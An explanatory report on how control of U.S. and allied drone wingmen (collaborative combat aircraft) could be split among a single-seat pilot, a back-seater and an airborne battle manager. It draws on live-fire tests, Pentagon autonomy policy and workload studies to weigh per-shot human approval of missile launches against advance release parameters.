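# Who should control collaborative combat aircraft: the single-seat pilot, the back-seater or the airborne battle manager

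## The drones, the possible controllers and the decision to fire

Collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) are jet drones that fly and fight alongside crewed military aircraft. A person gives a CCA a task, such as searching a block of sky or escorting another aircraft, and onboard software, rather than a remote pilot, flies the drone. CCA are also called wingmen, after the pilots who support a formation's leader. Wingmen can carry air-to-air missiles, so someone has to decide when to fire. Who that should be, and where that person should sit, is still an open question.

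The U.S. Air Force is buying two CCA designs. General Atomics builds the FQ-42, also called Vengeance and Dark Merlin, and Anduril builds the FQ-44 Fury. Their prototypes, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, first flew in the second half of 2025. *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that the Air Force ordered production versions of both in June 2026 for a mixed first fleet intended mainly for air-to-air combat. According to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*, the service requested $996.5 million to buy CCA in fiscal 2027 and another $1.37 billion for further development. In late 2026 the aircraft are in production and testing, and the Air Force hopes to field the first ones before the end of the decade. Australia's wingman, the Boeing-designed MQ-28 Ghost Bat, fired an AIM-120 missile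 at a target drone in December 2025.

Three people could plausibly be the controller, the person who controls a drone wingman at a given moment. The pilot of a single-seat fighter such as the F-22 or F-35 is close to the drone but already busy flying. An F-22 pilot has controlled an FQ-44 from the cockpit. A two-seat fighter such as the F-15EX or F/A-18F also carries a back-seater, usually a weapon systems officer, who runs the sensors and weapons while the pilot flies. An airborne battle manager is an officer who does no flying and directs other aircraft from a console aboard a radar aircraft such as the E-7 Wedgetail.

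### What "control" contains

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, a press release of July 2026, includes a promise that a human operator "maintains command and control of the platform at all times." That sounds like one thing. In practice the word covers at least six powers, and different people can hold them:

- Launch and recovery: starting the drone, sending it off and getting it back on the ground. Somebody at the airfield can do this and never see the fight.
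- Flight safety: keeping the drone clear of other aircraft, the ground and closed airspace, and answering for it when something breaks. Australians use the word custodianship for holding this responsibility together with oversight of the drone's engagements.
- Tasking: telling the drone what to do (search here, escort that aircraft) without steering it.
- Target identification: establishing that a radar or infrared contact is a hostile aircraft and a lawful target.
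- Weapon authorization: the human decision that lets the drone fire at a target.
- Cancellation: calling off a task or an attack that is already under way, for as long as that still works.

Crews of ordinary fighters already share parts of the decision to fire with others. A controller on a radar aircraft will often tell a pilot which contact is hostile, and the pilot then decides whether to shoot. With a drone, the decision can be divided further, because the aircraft carrying the missile has nobody aboard to bring the separate judgments together.

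*Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* (Moscioni, 2025) quotes a division of tasks between human and machine that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, uses in its own work on air combat. A human may set the overall strategy, choose and rank the targets and pick the weapon, while software handles the details of maneuver and engagement tactics. This division is sensible, but it leaves unclear who should choose the moment of launch. That choice could be a tactical detail or the decision to kill, depending on how much has changed since somebody chose the target.

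Tasking and weapon authorization can also overlap. "Escort that tanker" is a task, but if the drone carries missiles and its software treats shooting at attackers as part of escorting, the order also gives permission to fire, which the controller may not have intended.

### One missile shot from start to finish

Suppose a drone wingman carries an AIM-120, the standard American medium-range air-to-air missile, and patrols some way ahead of the fighter it supports. A ground crew launched the drone, and it flew itself to its station. A controller in the air then took it over and told it to patrol an area with its radar on and report what it detects.

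When the wingman's radar picks something up, software joins the successive returns into a track, a running estimate of the contact's position, speed and heading. The track then goes over a data link to the controller's display. Up to this point the human has done little except watch. Another fighter, a ship or an E-7 can also supply the track, so the wingman may shoot at an aircraft that its own sensors never detected.

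A track is only a moving dot, and someone has to identify it. Software can help here too, by querying the contact's transponder or comparing its radar signature with a library, and then suggesting a label. The human considers that label alongside information the software may lack, such as which friendly aircraft have strayed from their planned routes, whether an airliner is running late, and what the rules of engagement (a force's standing orders on whom it may attack and when) allow that day. A person can add more at this step than at any other, and a mistake here is the hardest to undo.

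The controller then authorizes the attack by choosing the contact, the wingman and the weapon and giving the command. The wingman does nearly everything else. It turns toward the target, calculates the zone from which the missile can reach it, flies into that zone, passes the target data to the missile and launches it. This takes seconds if the wingman is already in range, but if it has to fly closer, minutes may pass between authorization and launch, and the information the controller relied on becomes outdated.

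The power to cancel matters most in that gap, and it requires a working data link. It shrinks quickly after launch. An AIM-120 first flies on its own navigation, with target updates from outside, then switches on a small radar in its nose and homes by itself, after which no controller can intervene.

### The YFQ-44A live fire

The Air Force has run a version of this sequence with a real drone. On July 15, 2026, it announced that a YFQ-44A from Edwards Air Force Base in California had fired an AIM-120 over the Mojave Desert, the first air-to-air missile launched from an American CCA. In preparation, the drone carried an inert missile early in the year so that engineers could see how it handled with the load. Later tests in a simulated environment checked the data link between the drone and the missile, and whether the drone carried out an operator's commands precisely.

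Mark Shushnar, the Anduril vice president in charge of the work, described the shot in a statement that Trevithick quotes. The drone took off, the company's Lattice software received a target track, an operator "tasked" the aircraft to engage the target, and the aircraft fired. A human therefore approved the attack on that one target, and Shushnar's word "tasked" implies that tasking and weapon authorization were a single command.

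The Mojave shot is good evidence that a human command can reach a Fury and result in a missile launch, but almost no evidence about how well a person judges a doubtful contact while doing other work. An Air Force spokesperson confirmed to reporters at Air Force Times' parent group that the missile was inert and the target was digital. With no real aircraft involved as a target, nobody had to work out whether it was a bomber, a friendly fighter or an airliner. Turkey's Kizilelma drone, like the Ghost Bat, had already fired at a physical target in December 2025. Neither the Air Force nor Shushnar disclosed where the operator sat, which would be the most useful fact for choosing between a pilot, a back-seater and a battle manager. An Air Force spokesperson said in July that the YFQ-42A would have its own live fire in the fall.

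The press release on the test contains two statements that fit together awkwardly. It states the Air Force's principle that CCA "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to release a weapon belongs exclusively to a human operator. It also quotes General Dale White, who manages the service's most important weapons programs, as saying the tests showed that CCA can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters."

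They can both be true. On the most natural reading, a human decides to shoot a particular target, and the drone then turns, calculates and releases the missile autonomously. White's "parameters" would then be things like which track to attack, which missile to use and how close to get first. But the same words would also fit a looser arrangement, in which a pilot marks out an area and a type of target, and the drone attacks any match it finds there. A spokesperson could still say that the human made the decision, because the human set the limits. The press release does not make clear which arrangement White meant, and the question of who should be the controller depends almost entirely on that.

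The promise of command and control "at all times" is hard to keep because radio links drop out, and a capable enemy will try hard to disrupt them. A drone that loses its link either breaks off the attack or finishes it on the controller's earlier instructions. If it finishes, the controller has made a decision beforehand, but nobody is in control of the aircraft when it fires.

### Approving each shot, or approving limits in advance

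A controller who approves each shot says yes or no to every contact the wingman presents. Approving in advance means setting release parameters, which are limits of target, area and time within which the wingman may complete an attack. An example is "any aircraft from that formation, west of this line, for the next ten minutes". The controller makes this judgment once, before anyone knows which shots the wingman will take.

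The Pentagon's definitions nearly match this distinction. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains that an autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." A semi-autonomous one can attack only individual targets, or "specific target groups," that an operator has selected. Between them is the operator-supervised system, which selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can step in. Approving each shot clearly makes a system semi-autonomous, but approval in advance could make it semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on how tightly the parameters describe the target.

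The Pentagon's examples of a specific target group include a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but once the flight moves, it can be unclear which aircraft belong to it. An article in Just Security describes a similar problem on the ground. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, and by the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The official definitions don't settle whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The problem comes sooner in the air because everything is faster. Suppose a controller approves an attack on four fighters. Two of them turn for home, two dive and disappear from radar, and three minutes later a pair of aircraft climbs out of the same valley. A wingman that needs approval for each shot has to ask again, but one with approval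 in advance may be free to fire, and its software has to determine whether these are the same two aircraft.

The main reason to approve shots in advance is that the enemy can jam the radio link. A drone that needs approval for each shot cannot fire once its link is jammed, which gives the enemy an obvious reason to jam it. One person controlling four drones, each with several contacts, may also be unable to answer in time. Air-defense commanders have given a similar kind of advance approval for decades by declaring zones and periods in which their crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Unlike a drone, however, those crews can still look at a contact, feel uneasy about it and hold fire.

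Approval in advance can nevertheless be more careful than approval of each shot. A pilot who is dodging a missile and taps "approve" on six prompts in half a minute has authorized six shots without considering any of them. A battle manager who spends five minutes drawing a small box over empty sea, checks it for civilian traffic and lets it expire after ten minutes has probably thought harder about each shot that follows. But advance approval cannot take account of anything that happens after the human stops looking, and this limitation becomes more serious as the box gets wider or lasts longer.

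Technology does not determine the choice, either. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognize and track targets and complete a whole mission by themselves. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call to attack or abort. The company and its customers have chosen to keep a person in a decision the drone could make alone. The same may well be true of the Fury, which, like the Altius, runs on Lattice. If so, switching from one form of approval to the other would take a change of settings and orders, and the change would not be visible from outside the aircraft.

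### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The U.S. Department of Defense sets its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force, a phrase that dates from the first version in 2012. Scharre, who led the drafting of that version, annotated the text of January 25, 2023 in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) and treats it as the first major update.

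The 2023 text may no longer be in force. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The update was still pending in July. The deadline passed on September 3, and it is unclear whether a new text has come out. The 2023 version is therefore the one to work from, but anyone about to sign an assignment of control should check the Pentagon's Directives Division website for the current issue before relying on a particular clause.

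"Appropriate" has no formal definition. According to Just Security, American diplomats at the United Nations defended the vagueness as deliberate in 2016, because the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon, the surroundings and the time available. The standard does not require constant human control or give one seat preference over another. The "commanders and operators" could be a fighter pilot, a back-seater, a battle manager or a general on the ground.

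Some of the directive's detailed provisions are more useful. Testing has to give confidence that a weapon will complete its attacks within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intended, and that if it cannot, it will break off or go back to the operator for more input. This suggests that the drone should check with the controller again about the two fighters that climb out of the valley, at least if the controller intended to hit those four aircraft and no others. The display must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, give feedback on the system's status, and offer clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

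The directive also requires more senior review for looser forms of approval. A purely semi-autonomous weapon needs no special permission. A weapon with any autonomous mode, even one that also has a semi-autonomous mode, generally needs approval from three of the Pentagon's most senior officials before formal development begins, and from three again before it enters service. One of the exemptions could matter for wingmen. It lets operator-supervised systems select and attack "materiel targets," meaning objects and not people, to defend crewed platforms against sudden or massed attack. A wingman that shoots down missiles headed for its own fighter might qualify, but one that hunts crewed enemy fighters would not. So if the Air Force ever wanted release parameters broad enough for the software to choose the targets, it would need senior approval that it does not need when a human approves each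 shot.

Congress may make the standard more concrete. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on June 10. The bill would require autonomous systems to allow human supervision, intervention and termination, have a fallback to manual control, give controllers adequate monitoring data, and record the data and logic behind target selection. The draft is not law, and in the fall the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to put robust safeguards into the final bill.

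### Five tests of a deliberate authorization

"Appropriate levels of human judgment" is too vague a standard for deciding which of the three candidates should control the drones. A more precise standard is whether the authorization to fire was deliberate, meaning that it passes five tests. Three of these tests closely resemble provisions in the directive or the Senate draft.

1. The person has the relevant information. That includes what the contact is and on what grounds, where friendly and civilian aircraft are, and what exactly the wingman will do on a yes. A red symbol with the word "hostile" next to it is a conclusion, and a controller who sees nothing else is only passing on somebody else's judgment.

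2. The person has time to weigh it. No fixed number of seconds will do, because an obvious case needs fewer than a doubtful one. A workable minimum is enough time to check the label against one other source and still say no. Time on the clock is also not the same as time free for this decision, since a controller may have half a minute and need all of it to stay alive.

3. The person holds clear authority. A commander has given this person, by name or by position, the power to authorize this wingman's weapons at this moment, and everyone else involved knows it. The test fails if two people each believe that they hold the power, and it fails if each believes that the other does. A handover, the transfer of a wingman from one controller to another in flight, is the likeliest occasion for either.

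4. The person can refuse or cancel. There has to be a working link and a control that stops the attack, and silence has to count as a no. If the wingman fires unless somebody objects within ten seconds, the human has a veto, which is a good deal weaker than a decision.

5. The person can be identified afterwards. A record shows who gave the authorization, what was on the display and what exactly he or she approved. The Senate draft's records of target-selection logic would cover the machine's half of this. They would not be enough if the log ended with "operator approved" and three people had been on the network.

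A decision can pass all five and still be wrong, since people with good information and plenty of time sometimes shoot at the wrong aircraft. If it fails even one, a human was present but their judgment may have made no difference.

Release parameters can also pass the tests, but the tests then apply when the controller sets the limits, and two of them become harder to meet. The controller needs enough information to judge contacts that have not appeared yet, which in practice means knowing what else could enter the box before it expires. Cancellation must still work if the link is lost, and a short expiry time is the only form that does.

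Engineers can build much of this into the drone and its software. A cancel command, a proper log and a display that shows the grounds for an identification could be much the same whoever the controller is. But whether the controller has enough time and clear authority depends on what else they have to do at that moment and on who else believes they are in charge, and both differ between the pilot, the back-seater and the battle manager.

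## Control by the pilot of a single-seat fighter

F-22 pilots, who fly alone, will be the first to control CCA from the air. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that an unclassified Air Force document treats the F-22 as the "threshold platform" for the drones, meaning roughly the aircraft that has to work with them first. The F-35 and the F-47, a new fighter that Boeing is developing, could come next. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the Air Force is also considering the F-16, F-15E and F-15EX, but will initially pair the drones only with the F-22.

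The Air Force has named the F-22 more readily than it has explained the choice. Aeronautics Magazine's *Air Force achieves breakthrough in pilot drone teaming with F-22 test* mentions two factors that probably mattered. The first CCA will concentrate on air-to-air combat, the F-22's specialty, and the newer F-22s are undergoing extensive modernization. TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* explains that the F-22 also has a new computing module called GRACE, which makes it easier to add software to the aircraft, including software for controlling drones.

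These reasons for preferring a particular airplane are unrelated to its crew size. Every F-22 and F-35 in service has one seat, so when the Air Force wanted its stealth fighters to lead the drones, that meant the pilot would control them alone. No public evidence indicates that the service compared one person with two and concluded that one was better.

### The October 2026 flight

F-22 pilots practiced first on a stand-in, the MQ-20 Avenger, an older jet drone from General Atomics. On October 21, 2025, one of them used a tablet to control an MQ-20 over a Nevada test range (Defense One, *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight*, 2025). In a later test, the pilot adjusted the drone's waypoints, sent it on patrol and had it carry out simulated attacks (The Aviationist, *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test*, February 2026). By June 2026, an F-35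 had also taken part in a command demonstration with an MQ-20, again with a tablet (Singsit, *Autonodyne’s Bashi tablet aids F-35 to MQ-20 remote command demo*, 2026).

In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot controlled an actual CCA, a single YFQ-44A Fury, for the first time. 曾 (2026) describes the test in *首次！座艙中直接下達指令 美F-22空中即時指揮YFQ-44A*, a report for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk based on disclosures by Anduril and the Air Force. Both aircraft took off from Edwards Air Force Base and met in the air. The pilot then sent the drone updated mission plans over a tactical data link, and the drone's software interpreted and flew them. The Air Force called the pilot's commands "high-level tactical directives" and said they resulted in dynamic maneuvers and simulated combat tasks.

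So the commands were coarse. A mission plan tells a drone where to go and what to do there, and the software chooses the headings, speeds and turns. The actions that the Air Force and Anduril described amount to tasking, though the Air Force's name for the achievement sounds as if it covers nearly everything a controller could do. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) repeats that name, "airborne tactical command and in-flight control".

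None of the statements 曾 relays describes a weapon authorization. The simulated combat tasks may have included a pretend shot, but authorizing one at a target agreed on in advance would require little judgment from the pilot. So the Air Force has not yet shown publicly, here or in the July live fire, that a pilot can judge a doubtful contact and authorize a wingman's shot while also flying the F-22 in combat.

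The conditions were also favorable. The flight involved only one drone, and the units behind it included the 412th Test Wing and the 422nd Test and Evaluation Squadron, whose people presumably knew the aircraft and the plan far better than an ordinary squadron would. A harder trial was due in December 2026. Lt. Col. Lyndon Bartlett, operations director of the Experimental Operations Unit, which works out how the Air Force should fight with CCA, said the drones would join crewed aircraft that month in Emerald Flag, their first large-scale exercise.

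### Why a pilot is a natural choice

Each fighter formation has a flight lead, a pilot who decides where the others go and which of them attacks what. Penney (2022), a fellow at the Mitchell Institute, an air-power think tank, argued in *Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming* that a nearby pilot should manage drones much as he or she would lead a crewed formation. Penney pointed out that decades of experience have already shaped the procedures of human formations. Engineers can copy these procedures instead of inventing new ones.

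Control by the pilot also makes one person answerable for the whole formation, crewed and uncrewed. If a wingman shoots down the wrong aircraft, investigators know whose cockpit recording to look at first. Nobody has to hand over the drone during an attack, and nobody in another aircraft can believe they had authority over it. No other arrangement would do much better at making authority clear or identifying the responsible person afterwards.

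The comparison with a flight lead fails, however, when it comes to firing weapons. A human wingman who receives a target still looks at it and can decline to shoot if something seems wrong. The lead relies on that second look without thinking about it. With a drone, the lead must make the decision, because the U.S. Air Force's rule is that only a human releases weapons. A pilot leading four drones therefore has more firing decisions to make than a pilot leading four people. This is probably the biggest flaw in the analogy, and better flying software does not fix it.

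The pilot's closeness to the wingman strengthens the radio link. A radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so a wingman 20 kilometers from its controller receives a signal a hundred times stronger than it would from the same transmitter 200 kilometers away. A jammer in a given place needs a hundred times the power to drown out the stronger signal. A larger aircraft can make up some of the difference with a bigger antenna and more power. The pilot's advantage matters most for cancellation. A short link also lets a stealth fighter transmit at low power, which makes it harder to find.

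Being close also gives the pilot a second source to check the drone's track against, because the fighter's radar and warning receivers cover much of the same sky as the drone's sensors. A target at missile range, say 60 kilometers away, is still only a symbol on a screen for the pilot, as it is for everybody else.

Most of the Air Force's fighters have one seat. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the service wants at least 500 CCA by 2032. If only two-seat fighters could lead them, most American fighter squadrons would have to fly without drones or rely on a controller from elsewhere.

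### One person's attention

A lone pilot has to fly the fighter, avoid being shot down and judge the drone wingmen's targets. Two jets flying toward each other, each at 270 meters per second (a little below the speed of sound), close about 32 kilometers every minute, so a contact that appears at 100 kilometers is 40 kilometers away less than two minutes later. In that time the pilot is working the radar, watching for missiles, talking on the radio and keeping track of the other crewed fighters, and can give the drones only the attention that remains.

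The drones tend to need attention when the pilot is in danger, because the enemy fighters they request permission to shoot are often the same ones that threaten the pilot. A pilot who is evading a missile will put survival first, and should. In a two-seat fighter, the back-seater could take over the drones for the half minute this takes. An F-22 pilot can only ignore their requests or answer without looking at them properly.

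On December 1, 2026, Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the Air Force's acquisition office, told a conference on military simulation and training that operators in general already face "a massive cognitive load". He said of the drones and their sensors that "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected". His warning carries more weight because his office oversees buying CCA and he does not oppose them. He wanted technology to make a complex battle simple for the person in the middle of it, and was not arguing for a second crew member.

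How bad the problem gets depends on how many drones each pilot controls, which the Air Force has not publicly settled. Trevithick cites past proposals of three to eight drones per fighter, and Penney mentioned industry studies with six or seven. The planned fleet of 500 drones alone implies a fairly high number at first. The Air Force received 187 operational F-22s and has since lost a few, so there would be almost three drones per F-22 even if every F-22 could fly.

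Some invented but not extreme figures show why the range matters. Suppose each drone needs 20 seconds of the pilot's attention every two minutes. Three drones then take half of the pilot's time, six take all of it, and eight need more time than the pilot has. Problems start well before six, because two drones can need attention at once. One then has to wait, and the situation has changed by the time the pilot gets to it.

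### Autonomy and the simple prompt

The usual reply, which has some merit, is that these figures are too pessimistic because good autonomy will need much less than 20 seconds. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported in November 2026 that CCA running Hivemind, Shield AI's autonomy software, had flown in a multi-aircraft formation and carried out tactics for air combat beyond visual range. A pilot whose drones can do that does not need to position each one. The interface can also be simple. In a Lockheed Martin press release (2025) after an F-22 test that year, OJ Sanchez, who runs the company's Skunk Works, spoke of single-seat aircraft commanding drones with "simple and intuitive interfaces in the cockpit".

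In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, ground operators found three drones relatively manageable and more than six much harder, partly because the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of drones. Three drones make three pairs that could get in each other's way, and eight make 28. Grouping the drones into teams and letting operators manage each team's behavior instead of each drone's reduced the complexity. A fighter pilot could presumably manage a pair or a flight of wingmen the same way.

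But grouping mostly saves work on tasking and flight safety. Four drones flying as a team can still find eight contacts, and someone has to judge each one. Better autonomy may add to this work, since drones that search well find more contacts. If the Air Force keeps its rule that a human decides every shot, firing decisions will be the work left after software takes over the rest.

A yes-or-no prompt with only the word "hostile", a symbol and two buttons would speed up those decisions, because the pilot can answer it in a second or two. It is good enough for saying yes, but to say no the pilot needs a particular reason to doubt the label, which the prompt doesn't give. The identification may rest on one sensor, or on a radar return from 40 seconds ago. There may be conflicting data from another source, or a damaged friendly fighter returning through the same airspace. Pilots who can't see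 any of this will rarely have a reason to refuse, even though they have the power to.

Cropsey compared the ideal interface to a phone, which is complex inside but simple to use. He also said that if a lethal decision isn't "largely intuitive" for the person in the heat of battle, the designers have more work to do. Making decisions intuitive is a sound aim for tasking but risky for weapon authorization. A phone user can close an app opened by mistake, but a pilot whose wingman has fired an AIM-120 soon can't do anything about it.

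A better prompt would still be short. It could show the source and age of the identification, any disagreement between sources, and the nearest friendly or civilian aircraft, with a "keep watching" button next to yes and no. The pilot might take five seconds to answer it instead of two. Designers could recover some of that time by showing the details only when the sources conflict, but the software can detect only conflicts in its data. If nobody has entered the late airliner, the sources will all agree and the pilot won't see the details.

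### What the simulators have tested

*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) is the closest published test of a lone pilot directing several drones. Its 28 participants each flew an F-16 simulator alone, using a tablet to direct four CCA. Half were military pilots who averaged about 1,600 flight hours and had flown aircraft including the F-16, F-15 and F-35, as well as the Apache helicopter. The other half had almost no flying experience. Each participant flew four missions of up to 15 minutes against enemy air defenses, and in each had to sort five contacts into real targets and decoys.

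The tablet gave each contact a confidence score that combined the drones' sensor data. Under the rules of engagement, participants were to treat a score above 80 percent as a recommendation to attack. They could also check the score against the data from the individual drones. To add workload, the experimenters turned some fishing boats hostile in two of the missions, and participants had to steer around them. The scores were right for all five contacts in one mission, for none in another and for two out of five in the remaining two.

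Scielzo and Lin were mainly interested in trust, which they had participants rate throughout each mission. They concluded that these ratings were a useful diagnostic and that certain other measures predicted both trust and performance. Their setup is more useful than that conclusion for deciding who should control the aircraft, but it has limits. Every participant had four drones, so the study can't show whether two would have been easier or six impossible. Participants had fifteen minutes for five contacts, or three minutes each, which is more time than a pilot could expect in air combat. The scores were also wrong for 11 of the 20 contacts, and anyone would learn to distrust a display that was wrong so often. A system that is right 99 times out of 100 is probably more dangerous in this respect, because the pilot would get used to not checking it.

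The Navy ran a more realistic trial in its Joint Simulation Environment, where F-35 pilots used touch-screen tablets to control several CCA, according to *F-35 pilots and Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft hone tactics* from NAVAIR, the Navy's aviation procurement command. NAVAIR presented this as a demonstration of tactics. It is evidence that one pilot can work the controls, which is easier than judging targets well.

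The best available comparison for how workload grows with fleet size comes from drone pilots. *FleetScape* (2026) tested a mixed-reality display that shows a fleet of drones on a virtual sand table, with pilots supervising fleets of three sizes. The pilots rated their workload on the Bedford scale, which measures spare mental capacity from 1 to 10, where a 6 means little capacity left for anything else. The average rose from 4.17 with the smallest fleet to 5.83 and then 6.33 with the largest, while the pilots' awareness of the situation got worse. The exact figures deserve little weight because individual ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 2. However, these pilots had an interface designed for the purpose and did not have to fly a fighter at the same time, so a single-seat pilot's workload would probably be higher.

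*Mental Workload Estimation Based on Physiological Features for Pilot-UAV Teaming Applications* describes an experiment in which participants flew a simulated search-and-rescue mission while also answering pop-up requests from drones, each announced by a beep. For each request, they searched nine grayscale images for a person and answered yes or no. The answer was simple, but examining the images took time. The experiment differs from combat in that participants had to treat the drones' requests as their top priority, while a fighter pilot under attack has to put flying first.

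The Air Force knows it needs better evidence. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Fights On* (2025) describes research on how pilots manage several uncrewed fighters from the cockpit, specifically when they order an attack. In the summer of 2026, researchers measured the workload of F-35 pilots at Misawa Air Base in Japan as they trained with computer-generated wingmen during the exercise Valiant Shield. Maj. Robert Pluneda, an aerospace physiologist at the base, said in U.S. Pacific Command's *Measuring the Mind of the Warfighter* (2026) that people in combat roles often fail to recognize when their own workload peaks. This is a concern for any plan that relies on pilots to say when they have too much to do.

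### How overload would show

If pilots can't be counted on to notice their own overload, commanders will have to look for it in the records. The most worrying sign is a pilot who accepts prompts without inspecting them. This looks like efficiency in a log, because the pilot answers quickly, always says yes and never appears to open the sensor data. Real contacts won't reveal the problem as long as the software is right, but instructors can find it by adding false contacts to training missions, much as Scielzo and Lin used misleading scores. Scielzo and Lin recorded how often participants followed the system's recommendations, whereas instructors should focus on how often a pilot approves the false contacts.

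An aircraft at 270 meters per second covers about 8 kilometers in 30 seconds, so if the pilot takes that long to approve a shot after the prompt, the situation may have changed. The contact may have turned away, or a friendly fighter may have moved in behind it. Prompts should therefore expire after a short time to prevent launches based on outdated approvals, although this also means more missed chances to fire.

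The third sign is idle drones. Prompts expire because the pilot is busy, and the drones circle with their missiles unfired. Sometimes one drone takes all the pilot's attention while the others wait. Citing earlier research, Scielzo and Lin note that a system that disappoints its operator can lead to distrust, extra workload and micromanagement. A pilot who is steering one drone turn by turn has little time for three more.

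For the decision to fire, idling until the pilot gives approval is the safest way for the drones to fail, because nothing gets shot by mistake. It is also the failure commanders will tolerate least, because they will have paid for four armed drones and seen only one fight. They could give each pilot fewer drones, but it is quicker to let the pilot approve attacks before the fight gets busy, so that the drones no longer need approval during it.

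## Control by a second crew member in the F-15EX or F/A-18F

In a two-seat fighter, the pilot can fly and defend the aircraft while the back-seater tasks the drones and assesses what they find. The main candidates are the F-15EX Eagle II, which the U.S. Air Force is buying, and the F/A-18F Super Hornet, which the U.S. Navy and the Australian air force fly.

The F-15EX doesn't always carry a back-seater, though. According to Sandboxx's *America's F-15EX could wear many hats in a 21st century fight*, it can fight with only a pilot aboard, so that it can replace the single-seat F-15C, and testers have often flown it that way. The pilot then has to do everything alone, as in an F-22.

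### How the crew would share a shot

Boeing, which builds both fighters, envisions the pilot concentrating on flying and survival while the weapon systems officer manages the drones, according to Army Recognition's *Boeing's F-15EX multirole fighter jet to lead MQ-28 Ghost Bat drones*. FlightGlobal describes a Boeing video in which an F-15EX crew member uses menus to assign tasks and rules of engagement to several Ghost Bats.

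In a missile attack, the back-seater would probably take control of a wingman after it launches and send it to patrol. When the wingman detects something, the back-seater would identify the contact by comparing the wingman's track with the F-15EX's own radar and reports from other aircraft. Meanwhile, the pilot would keep the fighter out of range of enemy missiles and could point out anything that doesn't fit the identification. One of them would authorize the attack. The back-seater would then watch the wingman close in and cancel the attack if the situation changed.

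It is unsettled whether the pilot or the back-seater authorizes a collaborative aircraft to fire. Air Combat Command's *F-15E Strike Eagle* describes the back-seater of the older F-15E as running the sensors, monitoring threats and weapon status, and selecting targets. Selecting a target is separate from firing at it, and which seat can arm and release a fighter's own weapons varies with the aircraft and the weapon, so a commander has to check the flight manual for each type. In the Apache attack helicopter, either crew member can fire.

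Firing a wingman's missile doesn't depend on those switches. The command travels from a display over a data link, and designers could put the control in either cockpit or require both crew members to agree. Because today's cockpit layout doesn't determine who authorizes a wingman's shot, the commander's orders have to name the seat.

The Ghost Bats in Boeing's video are unarmed and only scout ahead, so the video illustrates tasking but not the harder problem of controlling weapons release. If they carried missiles, the crew could set release parameters through a menu of rules of engagement. A back-seater could probably set them more carefully than a lone pilot, but would still be choosing among options written before the flight.

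### The Valiant Shield flight

An F-15EX from the 85th Test and Evaluation Squadron has flown beside a Ghost Bat, but there is no public evidence that its crew controlled the drone. On July 2, 2026, U.S. Pacific Air Forces released photographs of the two aircraft over the Philippine Sea during the exercise Valiant Shield. The command said the flight demonstrated "the future of human-machine teaming". *Ghost Bat conducts MUM-T flight with F-15EX* (Kadidal, 2026) notes that the command did not specify what the aircraft did together.

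Newdick (2026) wrote more bluntly in *F-15EX And Ghost Bat Team Up Over Pacific During Valiant Shield* that the fighter may have had no connection to the drone, and that the two may have flown in formation only for a photo. Neither writer reports who sat in the rear seat, or whether anybody did. There is stronger evidence for control from a single-seat fighter, since Stassis reported in October that an F-22 pilot had directed a Fury in flight.

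### The case for filling the seat

Brian Hartwig, a Boeing executive and former Navy fighter pilot, argued at the Dubai air show that future crews will have to manage an enormous amount of information, especially once they have drones. A back-seater with a large display could take on much of that work while autonomy is still immature. Boeing's *The Future of Air Superiority* (2025) describes the weapon systems officer as evolving into an "operator and battlespace manager".

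Boeing has a commercial interest, because it sells the fighter and designed the MQ-28. Hartwig said the company was still studying in the lab how to keep drones from radically increasing a crew's workload, so Boeing was promoting the idea before it had the evidence to support it. His point about immature autonomy also suggests that the back-seater will matter less as the software improves. That may be true for tasking, but as long as a human has to decide every shot, someone still has to judge the contacts. This is a better argument for a second crew member than Hartwig's.

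The F-15EX's test crews have been more tentative. In 2024, Maj. Aaron Eshkenazi, an F-15EX test pilot, told reporters that the rear seat could hold a weapon systems officer, "a cyber person" or an air battle manager, depending on the mission. Maj. Joshua Judy, a weapon systems officer in another test squadron, said testers were considering whether the back-seater should take on command and control, battle management or some combination. He also said the large, customizable display made it much easier to combine information than the F-15E's four screens did. Newdick, who quotes both men, notes that tests of the F-15EX with CCA had not yet begun.

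The choice among those specialists would matter a great deal for weapon authorization. A weapon systems officer already selects targets, and a battle manager tracks who is where. A cyber specialist might be very useful on some missions, but would probably need a lot of extra training before judging whether a distant aircraft is hostile.

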